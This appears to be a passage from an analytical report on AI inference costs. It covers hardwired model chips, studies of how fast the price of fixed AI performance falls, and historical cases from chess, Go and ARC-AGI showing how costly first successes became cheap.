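Li's 4.85-fold figure comes from a script that counts 243 logic gates for a fixed multiply-and-add unit and 1,180 for a general one. When Li built a single neuron on an FPGA, the saving was 1.81-fold, and an allowance for extra wiring brings the estimate down to 1.62. Li then tried a complete small network, but the hardwired version needed 15 times as much logic as the ordinary one and didn't fit on the FPGA. This is because an ordinary design reuses the same few multipliers, while a hardwired one needs a circuit for every weight.

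Ganti and Xu's design is less specialized than the others. It keeps the weights in read-only memory on the chip but processes them with 1,722 programmable cores. A program searched for a good layout and calculated the speed from formulas. With every core at its widest setting and never idle, those formulas give at most about 28,300 tokens a second, so the figure of 29,809 tokens a second must include some speedup from speculative decoding.

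### Silicon for a large model

The HC1 holds 8 billion weights, and The Next Platform reports that the next generation, HC2, should hold 20 billion per chip. Dividing a model's weights by those capacities gives the number of chips it needs:

| Model | Weights | HC1 chips | HC1 silicon (square millimetres) | HC2 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 9 | 7,300 | 4 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 120 billion | 15 | 12,200 | 6 |
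| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 84 | 68,500 | 34 |
| A 2.8-trillion-weight model | 2.8 trillion | 350 | 285,000 | 140 |

Liu and colleagues arrived at almost the same density by a different method, with 16 chips of 827 square millimetres for GPT-oss 120B.

Wccftech reports that Taalas has run DeepSeek R1 on 30 chips at 12,000 tokens a second per user, but Kaitchup calls the result a simulation. Going by the table, 30 HC1s could hold only 240 billion weights, too few for R1, so the result must be a projection for a later chip. For comparison, SemiAnalysis found that OpenAI's Jalapeño, a programmable chip, exceeds 700 tokens a second for one user on R1.

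The silicon itself is cheap. About 55 chips of this size fit on a wafer, so 350 of them take six or seven wafers if none are defective. At dust42's rough estimate of $20 per billion weights, the silicon for one copy of the 2.8-trillion-weight model costs $56,000.

Masks are the main expense, because each of those chips holds a different part of the model and needs its own wiring. Liu and colleagues estimate that new masks for an update cost $37 million for 16 chips, or $2.3 million per chip. At that rate, masks would cost about $320 million for 140 chips and about $810 million for 350. Taalas would probably pay less per chip, since it changes fewer mask layers. Either way, only an operator with enormous demand for one model could justify the expense.

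### Before the model goes out of date

Llama 3.1 8B was already 19 months old when the HC1 appeared. Much of that time probably went into developing the underlying chip, work that Taalas doesn't have to repeat for each model. According to CBINEWS, only two of more than 100 layers change from one model to the next, so a factory could make most of the chip in advance. Taalas says it needs two months to go from new weights to working cards, compared with nine months for just the design of Jalapeño.

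Taalas hasn't yet shown this publicly with a second model. In February it expected to have a mid-sized reasoning model in its laboratory by spring and a frontier model on HC2 by winter. In August, Kwon (2026) reported in *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격* that the company had developed a chip for the small Llama model and was preparing products for larger ones.

How long a model stays worth running is harder to estimate. Liu and colleagues assume a model stays in service for three years, with new weights every year. Li thinks hardwiring suits products updated every one to two years, but points out that Llama 3.1 came out only three months after Llama 3. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) notes that leading models now come out every few months.

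Combining Taalas' two months with Liu and colleagues' estimate of $44.3 million for an update (masks, wafers, packaging and testing) shows how much this matters:

| Months the model stays competitive | Months of use after production | Monthly saving needed to repay the update |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | $11.1 million |
| 12 | 10 | $4.4 million |
| 24 | 22 | $2.0 million |

A newer model running on GPUs can also become cheaper than the hardwired one. Suppose a hardwired chip starts out six times cheaper than a GPU, while better models and software make the same quality 5 to 10 times cheaper on GPUs each year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for prices. The GPU would match the chip's cost in 9 to 13 months, the first two of which are spent producing the chip.

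Adapters offer a cheaper way to change a hardwired model. The HC1 supports low-rank adapters (LoRA), which add a small correction to the output of a fixed weight matrix *W*:

output = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*)

If *W* is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, *A* might have 16 rows and *B* 16 columns. Together they would contain about 131,000 adjustable numbers, 0.8% as many as *W* has. Adjusting them is often enough to teach a model a company's style or a specialized task, but it is unlikely to make a small 2024 model as capable as a good one from 2026, and it can't change the model's basic structure.

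Li proposes leaving more of the model adjustable. The chip would hardwire the feed-forward layers, which hold 60 to 70% of the weights, and store the matrices that prepare the attention calculation in rewritable memory. Li estimates that this would keep 70 to 80% of the energy advantage. But the chip would be larger, because by Li's figures rewritable memory takes 2.5 times as much area per bit as hardwired storage.

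An operator can also run new models on GPUs and hardwire a model only once it has steady, high-volume use. AMD agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to sell Taalas's technology in systems that also contain AMD GPUs (AMD, 2026). Kwon reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, still expects GPUs to keep most of the AI chip market because they can adapt to new models.

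## Price records for a fixed level of AI performance

The faster the price of a given level of AI performance falls on ordinary GPUs, the sooner a hardwired chip stops being worth running. Researchers' estimates of this decline range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. The researchers priced different things over different periods, which explains much of the range.

### Following the cheapest model

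Many of these studies start from a chosen benchmark score. The researcher lists the models that reach it in order of release, keeps each one that was cheaper than all before it, and fits an exponential curve to the remaining prices:

ln(price) = *a* − *bt*

With *t* in years, the price falls by a factor of e^*b* each year.

In 2025, Epoch AI applied this method to six benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and chat. The group measured price in dollars per million tokens, counting three input tokens for every output token, and used the scores of past record-setters as thresholds. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, GPT-4's score was 33%. These models successively lowered the price of matching it:

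| Date | Model | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The fitted curve falls 40-fold a year, but the actual price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year. The curve is steeper because it starts at $53, above the first actual price, and ends at $0.08, below the last. Nearly all of the drop in the actual price came in the first 14 months.

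Across all the benchmarks and thresholds, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The 900-fold rate is extrapolated from a short series. Judging by the published prices, it is the rate for matching GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA Diamond, for which Epoch AI had four models released over seven months. The price fell 62-fold in that time, from $7.50 to $0.12. The last of the four, Phi 4, scored exactly 53%. If it had scored one point lower, the next models to qualify would have been DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the same method would have given about 150-fold a year. Scores on this exam from Epoch AI's two sources differed by 2.9 points on average, so a one-point difference is well within the noise.

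### Pricing the whole test

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) shows how far the price of a token and the price of a task can diverge. To solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million in December. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold but the total cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have become roughly three times as expensive.

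Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by pricing whole benchmark runs. They multiplied the token counts from Epoch AI's tests by the cheapest provider's prices, which they collected from archived pages of Artificial Analysis. Their paper, first published in November 2025 and revised in March 2026, uses prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Its largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models.

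They then estimated how the price changes over time if the score stays the same:

ln(price of a run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂*t* + error

Here logit(score) = ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 100%, so going from 50% to 75% counts about as much as going from 90% to 96%. β₁ measures how much the price rises with the score at a given time, and the price at a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. The estimate uses every model at its own score, so it doesn't depend on which models just clear one threshold.

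The main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price. A buyer who cared only about the benchmark would never have chosen those models.

| Benchmark | Annual fall, main sample | 90% interval | Annual fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6 times |

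Gundlach and colleagues summarize these results as a 5- to 10-fold price drop per year. The software estimate rests on only 13 observations, and its interval includes rising prices. This is a serious gap because repairing software is the closest of the three to paid work.

The rate of decline also varies with the score. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of stronger models may have benefited more from distillation (training a small model on a large one's answers) and from designs that use only part of the weights for each token. Weak models were also already cheap, so their prices had less room to fall. The first system to reach a new level of performance would start in the highest band, so the price of that level might fall quickly at first and more slowly later.

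### Why the estimates differ

Gundlach and colleagues say their figures are lower because they priced whole runs, studied a later period and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The larger sample is the most convincing explanation, because a single model can change a short series a lot.

Token counts probably explain less, because Epoch AI had already excluded reasoning models. For the other models, it compared six trends in price per token with the cost of running the test. In the largest discrepancy, the price per token fell 400-fold a year while the cost of running the test fell 200-fold.

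The effect of the period is harder to judge. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that prices may have fallen unusually fast in the technology's first years, which their data don't cover. But Epoch AI's fastest trends began after January 2024, and removing all earlier prices raised the median decline from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. If the difference is real, prices must have fallen very fast during 2024 and then more slowly in 2025.

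Epoch AI has since moved towards the lower range. In a February 2026 article, it estimated that prices fall very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year and said that the 2025 study isn't ideal evidence, because it leaves out reasoning models and is unusually vulnerable to models tuned for benchmarks.

*Cost-of-Pass* gives two more estimates, based on models available between May 2024 and February 2025. Gundlach and colleagues quote them as a 24.5-fold annual fall on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and a 3.2-fold fall on the harder AIME 2024. The method assumes that someone will always solve the problem, and takes the cheaper of the best model and a human expert:

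cost of a problem = min(price per attempt / success rate, expert's fee)

This helps to explain the slower fall on hard problems. Suppose models can solve 80% of the problems for 5 cents each, and an expert charges $15 for each of the rest. The average cost is $3.04 per problem, nearly all of it for the expert. Halving the models' price saves 2 cents per problem, but a model that solves half of the remaining problems saves about $1.50. *Cost-of-Pass* puts the average for AIME 2024 at $14.01 when GPT-4o and an expert are available, and at $2.03 when o3-mini and an expert are. The same calculation applies to an employer who needs every task finished, so the price of the tasks that models can already do may matter less than the number they can't.

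### How much comes from algorithms

To divide this fall into competition, hardware and algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues used the prices of open-weight models as a stand-in for cost, and assumed that better hardware cuts costs by 30% a year. Their results for the main sample give:

| Annual factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Fall among open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
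| Competition (total / open-weight) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Hardware (1 / 0.7) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms (what remains) | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The two benchmarks give similar estimates for the effect of algorithms and differ mainly in the effect of competition. The remainder of about 3 also changes little with the choice of hardware trend. Gundlach and colleagues used a 30% annual fall in cost, but the title of the source they cite refers to a 30% rise in performance per dollar. Using that rise would make the hardware factor 1.3 and the remainder about 3.5. Epoch AI's newer chip data show performance per dollar growing 49% a year since 2023, which gives a remainder of 3.1. That growth was uneven, however. Chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, and dividing by 1.91 would leave a remainder of only 2.4.

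All these trends use the peak speeds on chip makers' data sheets, so they miss part of the gain from specialized hardware. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does twice as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones therefore gets the same rating for both, and the saving from shorter numbers is counted as algorithmic progress. Data sheets also give little information about how well a chip's memory and its links to other chips suit a language model. On Epoch AI's measure, Nvidia's GB200 offers about 1.8 times the performance per dollar of an H100. SemiAnalysis measured a much larger gain from Hopper to Blackwell, 9.7-fold in tokens per dollar, though some of it came from software.

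Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Better use of each unit of computing would account for the difference, a factor of about 1.8. If this efficiency had improved as fast during the period Gundlach and colleagues studied, hardware and the software that runs on it would have contributed about 2.6-fold a year, leaving only 1.7-fold for better models. This low estimate is rough because it combines data from different years and kinds of work.

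Chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves also complicate the hardware trend. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and Nvidia's GB300 2.3 times. But the Google figure is based on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the Nvidia figure includes Nvidia's margin. If Google rents out its chips at close to the market price, Google keeps the saving and the price of inference doesn't reflect it. If competition later forces the price down, the method attributes the fall to lower margins, even though a specialized chip made it possible.

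The assumption about open-weight models also has problems. In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that many providers set prices for fast service, and hoped that choosing the cheapest provider would reduce the effect. Open models may also be catching up with closed ones. Epoch AI found that they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in 2026, while earlier estimates were as high as a year. If the gap narrowed during the period Gundlach and colleagues studied, some of the fall in open-model prices came from copying what closed models could already do.

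The earlier analysis provides a check on the hardware adjustment. It compared the prices of old and new models at about the same time, in mid-2025, so providers were running all of them on current chips and there was no hardware trend to remove. Among open models, prices fell 3- to 4-fold a year in a regression and about 12-fold a year when the researchers followed the cheapest model in each score band. Input tokens were getting cheaper almost twice as fast as output tokens, so tasks that need long answers benefit less.

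A technical gain of about 3-fold a year therefore seems reasonable for the most efficient models, but it includes gains from serving software and some chip design as well as better algorithms. That rate doesn't apply to the whole market. Among all open-weight models, including those an earlier model had beaten, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than expected from the hardware trend alone.

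### The rising cost of the best score

While the price of reaching a fixed score fell, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because record scores required larger models and longer reasoning.

Gundlach and colleagues compared the growth in scores with and without an adjustment for price to see how much progress depended on higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, the adjustment cut the annual gain in logit(score) from 1.30 to 0.68, so about half of the progress was associated with more expensive runs. The gain fell only from 2.6 to 2.2 in mathematics and from 1.1 to 0.89 in software engineering. These declines may be smaller because reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own attempts, improved models at these tasks without directly raising the cost of running them.

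The rise in frontier costs is less certain than the fall in the cost of a fixed score, because each benchmark had only five to seven record-setters. Still, the rise means a new capability is likely to cost more at first than the last one did, so even a fast annual decline will take longer to make it cheap.

### Estimates from 2026

Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) tracked five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the cost of reaching a fixed score had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost falls to about 8% of its original level in a year, a 13-fold drop. Unlike Epoch AI's 2025 study, it covers reasoning models and measures the cost of the whole task.

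Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, achieving that score cost about 30 cents per question with a model from OpenAI's o3 series. OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna matched the score less than 18 months later. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts Luna's cost at $0.0004 per question, a roughly 725-fold decline. That estimate probably includes an 80% price cut that OpenAI made three weeks after Luna's launch, since $0.0004 would have bought fewer than 70 output tokens at the original price. If so, the cost had fallen closer to 150-fold by the time Luna launched.

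Economists who study the whole market find much slower declines. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability rating for each model, and estimates that the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives more weight to heavily used models and finds a fall of 71% a year, or 3.4-fold. By contrast, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* reports that a given level of performance cost about a thirtieth as much in August 2026 as it had a year earlier.

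| Source | What it prices | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest model above a score | 9 to 900 times |
| *Cost-of-Pass* | A correct answer, from a model or an expert | 3.2 and 24.5 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole benchmark run | 5 to 10 times |
| Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a score | 13 times |
| CatalystNeuro | A task at a given performance level | About 30 times |
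| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Tokens, weighted by use | 3.4 times |
| Zhu | Tokens from all models on sale | 1.7 times |

Zhu's figure is low partly because it averages over every seller, including those that keep charging more for the same capability, while a buyer interested in one task can switch to the cheapest. But the lowest price per token among fairly capable models, which Zhu also tracked, fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year. So either much of the recent saving came from models that need fewer tokens, as in the FrontierMath example, or the faster estimates are too high. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price per completed task, but had token counts from only one date and for few of the cheapest models, so this result can't show which explanation is right.

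Zhu also found that prices fall in steps when new models appear. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, and the index did not fall from January 2026 until the cuts at the very end of July.

### OpenAI's price cuts

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced lower prices for two of the three GPT-5.6 models on 30 July. The third model's price fell in August, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). The prices below are for a million input and a million output tokens, and the launch prices are calculated from the size of the cuts.

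| Model | Launch price | Reduced price | Date of cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (small) | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | 30 July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (medium) | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 | 30 July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (large) | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 | 21 August 2026 |

The company then released the larger GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, so the price of its best public model rose even as its older models became cheaper.

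OpenAI attributes the July cuts to efficiency. It says Sol rewrote some of the low-level software that runs the models, which helped reduce the cost of serving by 20%, and that Sol's experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient. If the two savings multiply, the cost falls by about 30%. That would cover the cut to Terra and most of the cut to Sol, but it is too small to explain Luna's 80% cut. OpenAI also mentions better hardware use and less repeated work by agents. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, so some of Luna's cut probably came out of OpenAI's margin.

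OpenAI also claims that Luna performs about as well as the best models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the price per task, a 17-fold fall. This is close to Roodman's rate, though OpenAI chose which models and tasks to compare.

### Biases in the record

Small models may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, because developers can tune them for the tests or accidentally train them on the answers. Epoch AI's February 2026 article adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that models below a certain size may be unable to do general agent work. These problems especially affect fixed-score studies, because they look for the cheapest model that reaches the score.

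Zhu's data suggest that leaked benchmark answers could have a large effect on estimates of how fast prices fall. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could test showed patterns consistent with leaked answers. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but in one version of the calculation it reduced the estimated annual fall in price from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold. A leaderboard can therefore rank models correctly but still be a poor guide to how much cheaper a given ability has become.

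Subsidized prices can distort the record too. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* describes two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose developers raised their promotional launch prices after customers had adopted the models. A study that keeps only record low prices would count the promotion and ignore the later increase. OpenAI's August price for Sol was also promotional, guaranteed only until 21 November. With private discounts, large customers may pay much less than the list price. If those discounts have grown, actual prices have fallen faster than the published ones.

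The hardest bias to correct is that exam questions leave out much of what people do at work. Zhu's data include two benchmarks built from economically valuable work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, but only 11 and 12 models had scores on them, too few to estimate a price trend. OpenAI reports that Luna outperformed Anthropic's Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI uses as a measure of professional work, at an estimated cost per task nearly 99% lower. But a comparison of two models on one test, published by the company that sells the cheaper one, can't establish an annual rate of price decline for real work.

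## How long costly first successes took to become cheap

The price records above cover about three years, and most begin with a score that was never very expensive to reach. Records for individual tasks can go back further and have a clearer starting point. In chess, Go and a set of reasoning puzzles, a machine first did well at great expense, and someone later got a similar or better result cheaply.

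### Chess

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997. It searched through possible sequences of moves at 200 million positions a second, according to Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)*. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, describes a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. At least one supercomputer of the same type had over 4,000 processors, so Hsu estimated that more money could have bought a chess machine over a hundred times as fast.

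Special chips for bitcoin mining arrived after mining had become profitable, but in chess they came before the first success. Hsu started on a chess chip as a graduate student in 1985, 12 years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, so the lag as defined in this report is negative. Software later made such chips unnecessary. Programs on ordinary multiprocessor computers drew two matches with Kasparov in 2003. In late 2006, Deep Fritz beat the next champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2 on a PC with two Intel processors. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires on a mobile phone, scoring 9½ points from 10 games.

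IBM never sold Deep Blue, so the prices below are assumptions, good to perhaps a factor of two or three.

| Machine | Date | Positions per second | Assumed hardware price | Positions per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | May 1997 | 200 million | $5 million | 40 |
| Deep Fritz on a PC | December 2006 | 8 million | $5,000 | 1,600 |
| Pocket Fritz 4 on a phone | August 2009 | Under 20,000 | $500 | Under 40 |

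On these figures, the hardware for champion-level chess became 1,000 times cheaper in 9.6 years, or 2.1 times cheaper each year. The annual factor would be 1.9 if Deep Blue's hardware cost $2 million and 2.2 if it cost $10 million. The formula from the first section splits the 1,000-fold gain into two factors. Deep Fritz searched 25 times fewer positions because its software was better, and each position cost 40 times less, even though the PC had no chess circuits.

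The phone is a more extreme case. It evaluated no more positions per dollar than Deep Blue, so the whole 10,000-fold saving came from software that searched fewer bad moves. It may not have been as strong as Deep Blue, though, since its opponents in Buenos Aires were much weaker than Kasparov.

### Go

Go has far more possible moves per turn than chess, too many for brute-force search to work. AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, used neural networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions, so it had far fewer positions to search.

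| Version | Result | Hardware in play |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in May 2017 | 4 TPUs in one machine |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, published October 2017 | 4 TPUs in one machine |

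From the Lee Sedol match to the Ke Jie match, the number of chips fell 12-fold in 14 months, or about 8-fold a year, while the program became much stronger. Chip counts only roughly track cost, since the TPUs may not all have been of the same generation. The first step, from GPUs to TPUs, used specialized chips, but Google had already designed them for other neural networks. The second step, to fewer TPUs, came mostly from better networks that needed less search. AlphaGo Zero also merged two networks into one and stopped playing out quick games to judge a position.

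Free programs followed within about a year. Leela Zero, which volunteers trained on their own computers, began in late 2017. In 2018, Facebook's ELF OpenGo won every game against four leading South Korean professionals while running on a single GPU. It took 50 seconds a move, and the professionals had no time limit. Facebook released the trained network, so anyone with a gaming PC could use it.

Playing Go therefore went from needing a room of special chips to needing one graphics card in about two years, while the comparable step in chess took nearly ten. The two-year figure excludes training. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on about 2,000 GPUs for around two weeks, and home users benefited only because the company released the trained model for free.

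### Reasoning puzzles

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. People find the puzzles easy, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) mentions two who scored 97% and 98% on private tasks. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 became the first general model to come near that level. It scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with the limits lifted, according to *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test.

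The price drop from $4,500 to $11.64 per task in the first section, about 390-fold, was on this test. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* gives the $4,500 price for the 88% run, and a year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64. For the lower score, Aigazine compares o3-preview at $200 per task with GPT-5.1 at $0.674, a drop of about 300-fold.

These two starting prices are inconsistent. According to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*, the $200 estimate uses the token prices of o1-pro, another OpenAI model, and the more expensive run used about 172 times as much computing. At those prices, that run would have cost about $34,400 per task, not $4,500. The $4,500 figure is much closer to what the run would have cost at the prices of the ordinary o1, which charged a tenth as much per token. OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so nobody outside the company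 knows which estimate is more accurate.

| Run of o3-preview | Score | Price per task at o1 rates | At o1-pro rates | Later model | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited computing | 76% | $20 | $200 | GPT-5.1, 73%, $0.67 | 30 to 300 times |
| Limits lifted | 88% | $3,440 | $34,400 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 90.5%, $11.64 | 300 to 3,000 times |

Whichever rates we use, the fall in cost is ten times as large measured from the more expensive run as from the cheaper one. In the more expensive run, the model made 1,024 attempts at every puzzle and wrote about 43 million words per puzzle, which raised its score by 12 percentage points.

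The two scores in each comparison are close enough to treat as equal. Both come from the same semi-private set of 100 tasks, on which a score near 75% has a standard error of about 4 points, so a 3-point difference is within sampling error.

The models may not have been equally prepared for the puzzles. OpenAI told ARC Prize that o3-preview's training included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, and later models may have had even more practice. ARC Prize (2025) believes that developers' models now overfit to the first two versions of the test, by accident or on purpose. In one run, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the test's colour code, although the prompt never mentioned it. Some of the 300-fold fall in cost could therefore come from practice at this kind of puzzle, which wouldn't make other reasoning cheaper.

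Buyers couldn't get the performance OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024 until later models came out. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model that used less computing per question, and it scored only 41% to 53%.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports scores above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2 by mid-2026, and describes the cost per task as negligible. This suggests that the cost had fallen much further, but the description is too vague to calculate an annual rate.

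Programs built only for these puzzles are cheaper still, though weaker. CompressARC has 76,000 weights and learns each puzzle from scratch in about 20 minutes on a mid-range gaming card. If the card draws 200 watts, that uses around half a cent of electricity per puzzle. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million weights, reaches 45%. Savings like these are possible because the task is narrow, and a system doing a whole job wouldn't have the same room for them.

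### Frontier performance on a home computer

A broader measure is how long it takes before one consumer graphics card can run a model as good as the best in the world. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated 6 to 12 months for Nvidia's RTX 5090, which costs under $2,500. The first four rows below come from its data:

| Frontier model | Measure | First small model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | GPQA Diamond, 31% | Phi-3 Medium, April 2024 | 10 months |
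| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Users' votes in blind chats, rating 1,275 | Gemma 2 27B, June 2024 | 12 months |
| o1, December 2024 | Artificial Analysis index, 52 | Qwen3 30B, July 2025 | 8 months |
| o1, December 2024 | Users' votes in blind chats, rating 1,398 | None by August 2025 | Over 8 months |
| GPT-5 (medium), August 2025 | Artificial Analysis index, newer version, 42 | Qwen3.5 27B, by April 2026 | At most 8 months |

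The lag is a little longer when measured by people's judgments of the answers than by exam scores, which would be expected if developers tune small models for exams. The table uses a version of GPT-4 that came out three months after OpenAI first released the model in March 2023. Measured from that first release, the first two lags are 13 and 15 months.

The last row, from Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), suggests that the lag hasn't grown. But GPT-5 had higher settings than medium, and the match is uneven. Qwen3.5 27B did better than GPT-5 at agent work (55 against 46) and far worse on a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers (−42 against −10). A model with 27 billion weights can't store as many facts as a much larger one, and longer reasoning doesn't supply the missing ones.

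Hardware contributed little to this progress. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, a 2026 article on Hugging Face, tracks the best open model that could run on the top MacBook Pro. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes and its memory bandwidth rose by about half. Much of the improvement came from models that use only a small part of their weights for each token and from storing weights in as few as two bits each. The scores are for uncompressed versions, so performance on the laptop is slightly worse.

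The wait may be longer for harder work. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that a model running on an RTX 5090 will match GLM-5.2, a large open model, in roughly 18 months. Open models of any size also lag further in some skills than in others. The average lag is four months, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists six to seven months for cyber skills and about seven for reasoning about furniture assembly.

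The consumer lag measures when the last barrier to access disappears, because nobody can ration or reprice a model that people run at home. None of these lags is a cost ratio. A home graphics card usually serves one person at a time, so the same model may well be cheaper from a data centre.

### Two cases still running

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% for about $18,800. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts. The benchmark has only hundreds of games, so Astra still cost several times as much as a person.

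The cost has already begun to fall. When Astra could carry forward only its own notes between moves, its best score was 62.7%, for $26,100. With software that also preserved its hidden reasoning, the same model at the same setting scored 98.6% for $17,300. Turning reasoning off while using that software raised the cost to $23,500, perhaps because the model then needed more moves.

The fall in cost is harder to track for the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026, which used an estimated $6.5 million of tokens. No cheaper repetition with a published cost seems to have appeared by early December, and one would be little evidence that inference itself had become cheaper, because the published proof shows which approach works. In an invented breakdown of the original cost, the agents tried 50 approaches at $130,000 each and one worked. Anyone who had read the proof could try only that approach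 and spend $130,000, a 50-fold saving even if neither models nor chips had improved.

Hiding the proof only partly solves this. An experimenter could use a model whose training ended before September and cut it off from the internet, but would still have picked a problem known to be within reach, and might unintentionally steer the agents. A better test is to give each new system a batch of open problems and divide the total cost, including failures, by the number it solves. The batches would have to be about equally hard, which is hard to judge for unsolved problems.

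### Comparing the cases

| Task | Costly end | Cheap end | Cost ratio | Years | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champion-level chess | Deep Blue, 1997 | Deep Fritz on a PC, 2006 | About 1,000 | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| Champion-level Go | AlphaGo Lee, 48 TPUs, 2016 | AlphaGo Master, 4 TPUs, 2017 | 12 (chips only) | 1.2 | 8 |
| ARC-AGI-1, about 75% | o3-preview, December 2024 | GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 30 to 300 | About 1 | 30 to 300 |
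| ARC-AGI-1, about 90% | o3-preview, December 2024 | GPT-5.2 Pro, late 2025 | 300 to 3,000 | About 1 | 300 to 3,000 |
| General models | Best closed model | One consumer graphics card | – | 0.5 to 1.3 | – |
| Navier–Stokes | About $6.5 million, 2026 | None yet | – | Still running | – |

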